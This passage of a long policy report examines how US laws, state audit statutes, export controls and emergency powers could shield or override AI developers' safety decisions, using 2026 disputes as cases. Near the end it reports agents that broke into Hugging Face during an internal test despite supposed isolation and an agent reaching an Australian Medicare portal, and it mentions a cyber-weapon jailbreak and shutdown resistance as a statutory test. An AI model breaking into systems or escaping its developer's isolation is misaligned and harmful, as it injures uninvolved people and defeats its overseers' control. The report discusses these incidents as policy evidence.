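| Compulsory testing without a veto | Nobody under the testing law itself | Launch waits only until the testing deadline | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | No, unless Congress adds a clause |

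Every power in the table is for holding a model back or making it safer. None would let officials order Rowan to remove a safeguard, but they also wouldn't protect Rowan from punishment for refusing to remove one.

### Where the bills stand after the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

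Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before that happens. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its two main authors may disagree over a new version. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI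 systems that help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Neither account mentions a change to the emergency orders or the exclusivity clause.

The Senate negotiations had stalled before the election. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship when the Democrats take over in January.

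Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new safety agency. According to Crowell & Moring, the tests in its definition include whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The ban would restrict developers far more than an emergency power would, but it would apply the same published definition to all of them.

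President Trump can veto any of these bills. In September he said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new AI rules. If every member voted, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also have reason to hesitate over the FRONTIER Act, because it would give its emergency power to Lutnick while he remains Commerce Secretary. House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to his family influenced his decisions on chip exports.

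An exclusivity clause, which makes one procedure the only way to order a suspension, makes a bargain with the White House harder because it would take away the informal control over releases that the president's officials used in June. A bill that only adds a power would leave that control in place.

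## Outside evaluators and company boards as a buffer

A law can also let a third party make part of the judgement about a model. A developer profits from a launch, and an official may want to delay or hurry a model, or to please the White House. An outside evaluator that earns the same fee whatever it finds has less reason to favour a launch or a delay. If Larch's factory model has passed a respected evaluator's tests, an official who wants the launch postponed has to explain what the tests missed. The official can still act, as Commerce did against Fable 5 despite long outside testing, but Larch can then respond with evidence from outside the company.

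An outside evaluator can act as a buffer only if it is independent of government officials as well as the developer. Almost all the protections for evaluators in the laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026 are against pressure from developers.

### What "independent" means in the new laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI evaluators on 9 September. One of them, SB 813, creates a class of specially qualified auditors called independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and developers don't have to hire one of these organizations before selling a model. If a model later harms someone, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

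The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an organization maintains "independence from the party being assessed". The organization must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The text does not require similar independence from the agency, the governor or federal officials.

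The other law, AB 1405, covers a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company uses to comply with state AI law must join a public registry before doing so. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the law's detailed independence rules. An auditor may not check its own work. A person may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit, or audit a system for which they had material responsibility there in the previous 12 months. These rules all concern independence "from the auditee".

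AB 1405 also imposes a broader duty on auditors, who must exercise "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment". An auditor could cite this duty if the governor's staff called to ask for a harsher report. But the duty binds only the auditor, so the staff member who called would not have broken any rule in the act, and the agency that enforces the duty answers to the same governor.

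Illinois went furthest in making audits compulsory. Its SB 315, signed on 6 July, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of such companies. From 2028, each developer must hire an outside firm to audit it every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

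An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough to sell and cannot stop a launch, though a bad report could lead to a fine. A good report does not oblige any official to allow a launch.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks or biology, and prevents them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee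 of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Mascellino (2026) also describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

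The government appoints no auditors under the accord, and the companies will work out common standards at regular meetings. This limits officials' influence on paper, but the published accounts describe promises only by the companies, so an official who dislikes an auditor's finding can still ignore it. The signatories also accepted that their commitments might later become law. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work. If its members could request the auditors' reports, they would learn about weaknesses in unreleased models, and the accord would not limit how they used that knowledge.

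| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, if it wants one | The audited company | The developer, every year | The company |
| Who pays | The assessed company may pay market rates, whatever the result | Normally the audited company | The developer, whatever the result | Not specified; presumably the company |
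| Who registers or designates it | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can remove it | The agency, under procedures it must still write | The agency, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem | No official; the developer can hire another firm the next year | The company |
| Who sees the findings | Not specified; the agency and legislature get yearly reports on methods and funding | The audited company; the agency can obtain information when investigating misconduct | The developer; the public and state officials get a redacted copy | The board committee |

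None of the four bars officials from telling an evaluator what to conclude or from punishing it for its conclusions. Illinois does not license its auditors, which gives them some protection because officials have no licence to threaten to withdraw. But the lack of licensing also lets a developer seek out a lenient auditor, a weakness critics also found in Anthropic's draft bill.

Illinois also limits what officials can learn. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid note-taking. It may then redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify what it removed. State officials have a right only to the redacted copy. This makes it harder for them to use an auditor's findings as leverage, but also to notice when a developer has hidden something serious.

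The Illinois law could help Rowan, which refuses to remove a safeguard for a health agency. From 2028, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation, so Rowan could tell the agency that state law obliges it to keep the safeguard. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so the framework may not have to cover what the agency does with the model. Rowan can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the agency could press it to do so.

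### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give private evaluators a much larger role. The government would authorize and oversee private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from tort lawsuits for damages when customers misused their models.

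Suppose a criminal uses Larch's model to sabotage a factory, and the owner sues Larch for failing to prevent it. If a private body had certified Larch, the protection would defeat the claim, whereas an uncertified competitor would have to defend its precautions in court. Larch therefore has a financial reason to accept the body's standards, so the government does not need to order anyone to join. Private bodies could also hire specialists more easily and revise their standards faster than an agency could.

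The first version of SB 813 resembled this plan. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. This protection was weaker than Ball's, because the victim could still win. The legislature dropped both the certificates and the presumption before passing the bill.

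If certifiers compete, Larch would prefer the least demanding one. Ball's remedy is government oversight, with the power to revoke a careless certifier's authorization. But an official could use the same power against a certifier that the administration considered too strict, or too friendly to a company the president disliked. The certifier's clients would then presumably lose their protection until they found another one. The more valuable the protection, the more a threat to one certifier would worry every developer that relied on it.

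Ball's incentive, protection from lawsuits by victims, also would not have stopped the export-control letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that developers faced in June. A certificate could stop such a letter only if it bound other departments, as Third Way's proposed pre-launch clearances would.

### Registration, renewal and the choice of standards

An official who wants to influence an evaluator would usually start with its permission to operate. AB 1405 gives registered auditors reasonable protection, since the agency can act against them only for a violation of the act, and must give them written notice and a chance to respond. SB 813 leaves more to the agency, which must write procedures for suspending an organization. The grounds it must consider include failure to follow "appropriate standards" and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the organization's integrity, objectivity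 or competence. The agency needs some grounds like these to remove bad auditors, but it could also misuse them against an auditor who had cleared an unpopular company's model. From 2029 most organizations under SB 813 will also need to register under AB 1405, so the same agency could end their work in two ways.

Renewal puts a subtler pressure on evaluators. Under the original SB 813, a private body would have had reason to please the attorney general as its three-year term neared its end. The final act sets no fixed term, which removes that deadline but leaves an organization without a guaranteed period in office. A single long, nonrenewable term would avoid both problems, although the state would need a steady supply of new evaluators.

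Control over standards is the least visible way to influence an audit, because an official who can change the audit standards does not need to interfere with the result. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt additional professional standards on independence and competence, and SB 813 requires it to revise its criteria regularly. At the federal level, an administration that disliked usage restrictions could make evaluators mark a model down for refusing any lawful request, and Rowan would then fail even if its auditor was honest and nobody had threatened them.

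California's legislators considered different answers to this problem. According to CalMatters, under the original bill each private body would have written its own plan for reducing risk, and the attorney general would have set minimum requirements for those plans by regulation. A later version would have given the state more control. A new state commission would have written both minimum standards and more demanding ones, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the final act, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, but the agency writes the criteria for qualifying.

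Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has accepted as equivalent. The federal standard must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, but it need not protect auditors from federal officials. An administration could rewrite a guidance document much more easily than Congress could amend a statute, though Illinois could withdraw its acceptance.

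American universities show how this pressure can work. Private accreditors judge whether colleges meet academic standards, and students can get federal aid only at colleges whose accreditor the Education Department recognizes. Congress limited this power with a construction clause, under which the law does not permit the education secretary to add her own criteria for recognition. In April 2025, Trump nevertheless ordered her to hold accreditors accountable for diversity requirements he considered unlawful, if necessary by ending their recognition.

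That June the department told Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia had broken anti-discrimination law and therefore no longer appeared to meet the accreditor's standards. Within weeks the accreditor warned Columbia that its accreditation might be in jeopardy. The accreditor may have agreed with the department, and its own rules already required members to obey the law. But it had to judge Columbia while the department controlled the accreditor's own recognition. The construction clause was little help, because the department had told the accreditor how an existing criterion applied to a single university rather than adding a new one.

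A statute on AI evaluators would need to forbid that kind of message as well as formal removal. It might read:

> No officer or employee of the government may direct an evaluator's findings about a model, or suspend, remove or decline to renew an evaluator because of those findings.

An evaluator would have the usual trouble proving an official's motive, so the law should also let it keep working until a court has reviewed its removal. The government would still need a way to submit evidence. Officials could send an evaluator a report of a new jailbreak, for example, as long as they put it on the record and left the conclusion to the evaluator.

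### Boards, trusts and shareholders

Some developers have also built protections into their corporate structure. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit, so they can defend a costly launch delay more easily than directors of an ordinary company can, although courts give those directors wide discretion too.

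Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust adds another check. Its trustees own no stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board, so investors who want a faster launch cannot simply replace the directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, and a safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI agreed to keep that committee's power in an October 2025 settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could otherwise have opposed its restructuring.

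These structures help a company resist pressure from shareholders, which sometimes helps it resist pressure from government. Investors in another firm facing losses like those the Pentagon threatened in February might have demanded that it give in. A board with a public mission can decide to accept those losses. But it cannot make an agency renew a contract, and no trustee could have lawfully told Anthropic to ignore the export-control letter. A board may even conclude that its mission requires compromising with officials, since a company excluded from the market has less influence on how others use AI.

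### If the government owned part of a developer

The balance would change if the government became a shareholder. The press has raised the possibility of a federal stake in OpenAI, but no purchase appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The government's control would depend on the rights attached to its shares, as two deals from 2025 illustrate.

In August 2025 the government agreed to take almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would give officials little formal say over a release, especially since the foundation appoints the board. The government has more power through its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which was part of the terms of Nippon Steel's purchase of the company in June 2025. The share lets the president or someone he chooses veto certain decisions, such as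 closing a plant. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, when U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a site in Illinois that September, Lutnick told its chief executive that the administration would use its rights to block this. The company dropped the plan.

A government-held golden share in a frontier developer could let officials veto releases or usage restrictions. Most of the protective clauses in this debate would not cover this veto, because they limit what officials may do under public law, and the veto is a right granted by the company. For example, a ban on "requiring" a developer to withdraw a model might not stop officials from refusing to consent to its release. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid the government from holding or using such rights over safety decisions.

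Even a passive stake would create a conflict of interest. If the Treasury owned a tenth of OpenAI, an order that kept Anthropic's newest model off the market would tend to raise the value of the government's shares. Officials might have a good safety reason for the order, but Anthropic and its customers would have cause to doubt it. A stake could also make officials slower to restrict a dangerous OpenAI model. Requiring the government to sell its shares, or hand them to a trustee who has no contact with regulators, would reduce the conflict, but everyone would still know which company the government had chosen to invest in.

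## National security powers, exceptions and secrecy

Officials who cite national security can usually act faster, explain less and expect more deference from courts than officials who cite other grounds. Officials cited it for both the June export-control letter and the Pentagon's supply chain designation, so a statute that protected safety decisions "except where national security requires otherwise" would have changed little in 2026. A statute with no exception would stop the government from acting on a real threat that only its intelligence agencies knew about. Congress would also have to state which existing security laws it was overriding.

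### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country or reach a foreign national. The department can do this by publishing a rule or sending one company an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly sent unpublished letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national and applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

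Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers to questions without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and that the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

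Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as an export.

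A narrower theory is that some individual answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable, but it would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking every foreign user. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

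Courts might never decide any of this, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from ordinary lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section, which contains the exemption, also says Commerce doesn't have to invite public comments or hold a hearing. Apart from constitutional claims, a company can argue only that an official clearly exceeded their powers.

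That argument rarely succeeds. Judge Katsas, who also wrote the September 2026 opinion against Anthropic, rejected it in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The challenger was a Chinese spinning mill that the Commerce Department had cut off from most American exports over alleged forced labour. Katsas held that a challenger must show that officials broke a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute, and that an ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. He quoted an earlier ruling that called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Courts also defer more to the government when a statute concerns security or foreign policy.

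Anthropic would have had at least two arguments under this test. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to people from everywhere. That mismatch would matter a great deal in an ordinary lawsuit. But Katsas doubted that a department's breach of its own regulations could support this kind of claim.

The other argument relies on the statute. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice that the act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. If Commerce had skipped these steps, Anthropic could have argued that the department violated a specific requirement set by Congress. Commerce might have answered that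 the act also allows "interim controls", which Commerce's own letter cited.

Complaints about the exemption long predate this dispute. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, recommended that Congress repeal a similar exemption in the previous export statute, under which licensing decisions were "final and unreviewable". An independence statute could restore court review for AI models alone, leaving controls on missiles and chips as they are.

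### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other work, and it lets officials demand information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the act to require developers to report their safety tests. In February 2026, Pentagon officials threatened to use it to run Claude without Anthropic's agreement, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

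*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that what the act allows depends on what officials demand. Suppose an imaginary company, Rowan, supplies an AI model to a health agency. Ordering Rowan to serve the agency before its other customers is an ordinary use of the act. If the government orders Rowan to supply the same model but drop a limit in its contract, the two will argue about the terms of sale. If it orders Rowan to train a new version that does not refuse certain requests, it is demanding a product that Rowan does not make.

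Rowan could cite Commerce's rules for these orders, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. A usage restriction might count as a regular term, and a model without the refusal might count as an item Rowan doesn't supply. But Commerce could amend those rules without asking Congress.

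Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. This is a strong claim, given that nobody carried out the threat. Still, an order to build a less cautious model would interfere more with a safety decision than an order to delay a launch, because the company would have to create the risk itself.

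The act frees officials from ordinary rulemaking procedure, but it lacks the export statute's broad exemption from court review. Rowan could probably ask a judge whether an order went beyond the act. Refusing to comply in the meantime would be dangerous, because wilful disobedience is a crime. Congress renews most of the act for limited periods, and at any renewal it could bar officials from using the act to change a model's safeguards. Some senators already see the threat as a misuse of the act. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

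### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could order a developer to stop serving customers in a hostile country, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

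The act is poorly suited to cutting off Americans' access to a model, because it only covers transactions that involve a foreign interest. A 1988 change called the Berman Amendment also protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June letter, argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, but no court ruled on that argument.

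Judges can review whether an action falls within the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not let a president impose tariffs. If officials based a decision on classified evidence, they can show it to the judge without showing it to the other side. This puts a company at a disadvantage because it must answer evidence it cannot see, but secret evidence need not keep a case out of court.

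### Essential and dangerous at the same time

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it. In April, after the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

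The two positions can be consistent. A hospital may fear that the only factory making a certain drug will stop deliveries, and the factory is dangerous to the hospital because the hospital depends on it. If the Pentagon had feared only that Anthropic would withhold Claude during a war, ordering the company to keep supplying Claude would have made sense.

The Pentagon's risk memo, however, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model. Forcing the company to supply more software would not reduce that risk, because its engineers would still train the model. The two threats make more sense as ways to get the restrictions removed. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but said the "empty invocation of national security" is not a "blank check to punish and retaliate".

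Congress could make this kind of inconsistency easier to detect by requiring any official who restricts a model on security grounds to tell the reviewing judge which agencies use that model or are negotiating to buy it. The judge could then ask for an explanation. There may be a good one, since an intelligence agency can handle a hacking tool more safely than the public can.

### The government's case for acting first

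Officials sometimes know things a developer cannot. An informant in a foreign ministry might reveal that hackers plan to use a particular model against a power grid. The government could not tell the developer how it knew without endangering the informant, and the developer's own tests might show nothing wrong.

The public account of the June dispute does not fit that description well. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. If his account is right, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, so officials had little reason to keep the technical evidence from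 the company. But they may also have had secret evidence about foreign spies, which the letter hinted at without describing.

Speed is another reason to let officials act first. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and switched off both models within hours. A court would have struggled to hear both sides that evening.

The government's best evidence came a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its August technical report. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. In another incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's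 public health insurance scheme.

Both incidents undermine the claim that a developer can always be trusted to control its own models. The people at risk had not agreed to any test. When the victim is an ally's public service, the American government may have to answer for a company's mistake. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that officials may need to restrict a dangerous model, and cites the "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents".

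But responding to the Hugging Face attack would have required a different power from the one Commerce used in June. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A ban on selling the model would have changed nothing, and an export licence requirement would have affected only the foreign staff who worked with it. Officials would have needed the power to halt internal tests and a rule requiring OpenAI to report quickly. Even a fast order could not have stopped the attack, which was over before anyone had identified the attacker, though it might have prevented a second one.

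### How secrecy and broad wording weaken a guarantee

When officials keep their reasons secret, outsiders cannot distinguish a security decision from a favour or a grudge. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale in June, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. He had not issued them, so his reaction does not prove that Commerce had the same motive, but without a published reason, neither Anthropic nor its customers could rule that motive out.

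The four House members asked Commerce whether it had tested every comparable model against the same standard, what would make it lift the restriction, and who would decide. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary, so officials could have explained themselves to someone outside the administration without exposing their sources. On 26 June, Lutnick let some partners use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," but he did not publish the test those safeguards had met.

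Broad wording is as much of a problem as secrecy. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, finds that Commerce keeps expanding what it treats as "national security" when it blacklists foreign companies, without clear justification. In 2012 Commerce began to describe human rights abuses as contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, and from 2019 it blacklisted companies for them, including the spinning mill. Forced labour has little to do with military danger, though many people would support penalties for it. The court allowed the mill's listing partly because the statute lets the secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry it out.

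An equally broad exception in an AI law could cover almost any frontier model. Larch's model, for example, writes control software for factories. An official could call the factories critical infrastructure, the software a cyber risk, and Larch's lead over Chinese rivals a strategic asset. Each description might be partly true, and any of them would be enough to invoke a "national security" exception that the law didn't define.

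### Leaving national security out altogether

The simplest kind of exception excludes national security from a law's scope. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act preserves member states' powers over national security and exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes.

The word "exclusively" makes the second exclusion fairly narrow. A targeting program built only for an army falls outside the act, but if the police later use it to search for burglars, the act applies to that use. The test depends on the system's purpose, which a court can examine without seeing an intelligence report.

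An American statute with the same exclusion would still protect Fable 5, because Anthropic sold it to the public for ordinary work. It would probably not protect Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security customers, so the Pentagon could still have demanded changes to it. That may be a reasonable limit, provided the Pentagon could not punish Anthropic's other business if the company refused.

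The EU's general reservation for member states is much broader, because it depends on which power a government is using. Under an American statute that said "nothing in this Act affects the government's national security powers", Lutnick could still have sent the same letter and Hegseth could still have signed the same designation. European courts have narrowed the reservation somewhat. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a government that made phone companies hand over data could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security. An American court that followed the reasoning in the spinning mill case would be less likely to narrow the exception by interpretation, so Congress would have to narrow it in the text.

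### Secret orders in Britain

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets officials give secret orders about a product's design. The home secretary can send a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. This can include the ability to remove encryption the company has applied. A senior judge must first approve the notice, and the company can ask for a review. The company may not reveal that the notice exists without the government's permission.

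In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups stored by users anywhere in the world. Apple could not confirm this. It stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain and challenged the order before a special tribunal. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case and the names of the parties secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but the *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new notice seeking access to British users' backups.

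Commerce needed no judge's approval for its June letter, so the British system is stricter in that respect. Its secrecy would do more harm in some AI cases than in others. Nobody can secretly withdraw a model with many users, but the public might never notice if a secret order made Rowan remove its model's refusal to help with altering viruses. Evaluators who had approved the old version would also be vouching for a safeguard that no longer existed. If Congress allowed any secret orders, it could permit them for withholding or restricting a model but not for weakening its safeguards.

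### A temporary power with outside checks

The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, "regardless of the authority used". That last condition is the most useful part of the proposal, because Lutnick could not have avoided the checks by choosing export law, nor Hegseth by choosing the Defense Production Act.

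The government could disclose information about an order in stages. On the first day, it could publish the model's name, the legal power it used, the general type of danger and the order's end date. It could give classified evidence to a judge, to congressional committees and to company lawyers with security clearances. Details of a jailbreak could stay secret until the developer had fixed it. Customers such as Legion would then know enough to plan and to sue.

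A congressional override would be a limited check because the president could veto it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law in the normal way, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Congress could avoid this by making every restriction expire after, say, 90 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. The president would then need Congress's help to continue a restriction, though a deadlocked Congress might let a dangerous model back onto the market. A judge is better placed to handle a restriction during its first few weeks.

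### The June suspension under a seven-day limit

Suppose a statute lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model immediately, but the restriction lapses after seven days unless a judge extends it. The secretary must send the judge his evidence within 48 hours, and each extension can last up to 14 days. Federal judges may see classified evidence without a security clearance, but their staff and the developer's lawyers need one. The judge accepts officials' reasonable assessments of foreign intelligence, but decides for herself what the model can do and whether a narrower restriction would be enough.

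Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June. By Sunday evening the judge would have had the Amazon report, the government's own tests and any intelligence about foreign military users. She could have held a closed hearing on Wednesday 17 June. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, so it probably had staff who could attend. The restriction would have lapsed on Friday 19 June unless she extended it.

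If the jailbreak was the government's only evidence, she would have compared the government's tests with Anthropic's. If she had agreed with Anthropic that several models still on sale could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 would have made the public little safer, and customers would have regained access 11 days before Lutnick lifted the controls.

Given intelligence that foreign spies were using Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, the judge might have extended the restriction on that model and exempted vetted American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reached a similar arrangement for Mythos 5 on 26 June, after Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks". The judge could have ordered such an arrangement a week earlier and decided about Fable 5 separately.

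With strong evidence against both models, she could have kept them off the market until 3 July, three days longer than the actual controls lasted. The statute would not guarantee a shorter suspension, but someone outside the administration would have examined the reasons for it within a week.

The length of the first period matters a great deal:

| Restriction lapses after | Date | Days of restriction if no judge extended it |
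|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Monday 15 June | 3 |
| 7 days | Friday 19 June | 7 |
| 14 days | Friday 26 June | 14 |
| 30 days | Sunday 12 July | 18, because Commerce lifted the controls first |

With a 30-day limit, the dispute would have ended before the government had to persuade a judge. A three-day limit would have given officials only a weekend to prepare technical evidence, and a dangerous model might have returned to use because they ran out of time. Seven days is a reasonable compromise if the judge can take two or three more when she needs them to finish her decision.

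The limit would also change the negotiations. Anthropic made its promises about future models while its two best products were off the market, with no date for their return. If it had known that the government had to justify the restriction by 19 June, it could have offered to fix the jailbreak and refused the rest. Officials might try to get around the limit by sending a second letter on 20 June, so the statute would have to require new evidence for a new restriction. It would also have to treat any measure that in effect keeps a model from its users as a restriction.

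None of this would help a developer that agrees to an official's request, because no order would exist and no time limit would start. Congress could apply the same limit to requests, giving an official who asked for a delay on security grounds seven days to issue a formal restriction or withdraw the request in writing. OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the White House's request. Under this rule, counting from that day, it would have been free to launch on 3 July, six days earlier than it did, unless officials were willing to give a judge their reasons.

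## What central bank independence shows about legal guarantees

No legislature appears to have passed a law making AI developers' safety decisions independent of government direction, so nobody can measure how well such a law would work. The best-studied comparison is the central bank, which sets a country's short-term interest rates. A government facing an election tends to want low rates, because cheap borrowing creates jobs quickly and the inflation it causes comes later. Many countries have therefore passed laws that stop ministers from setting rates, and economists have been testing whether those laws work for more than 30 years.

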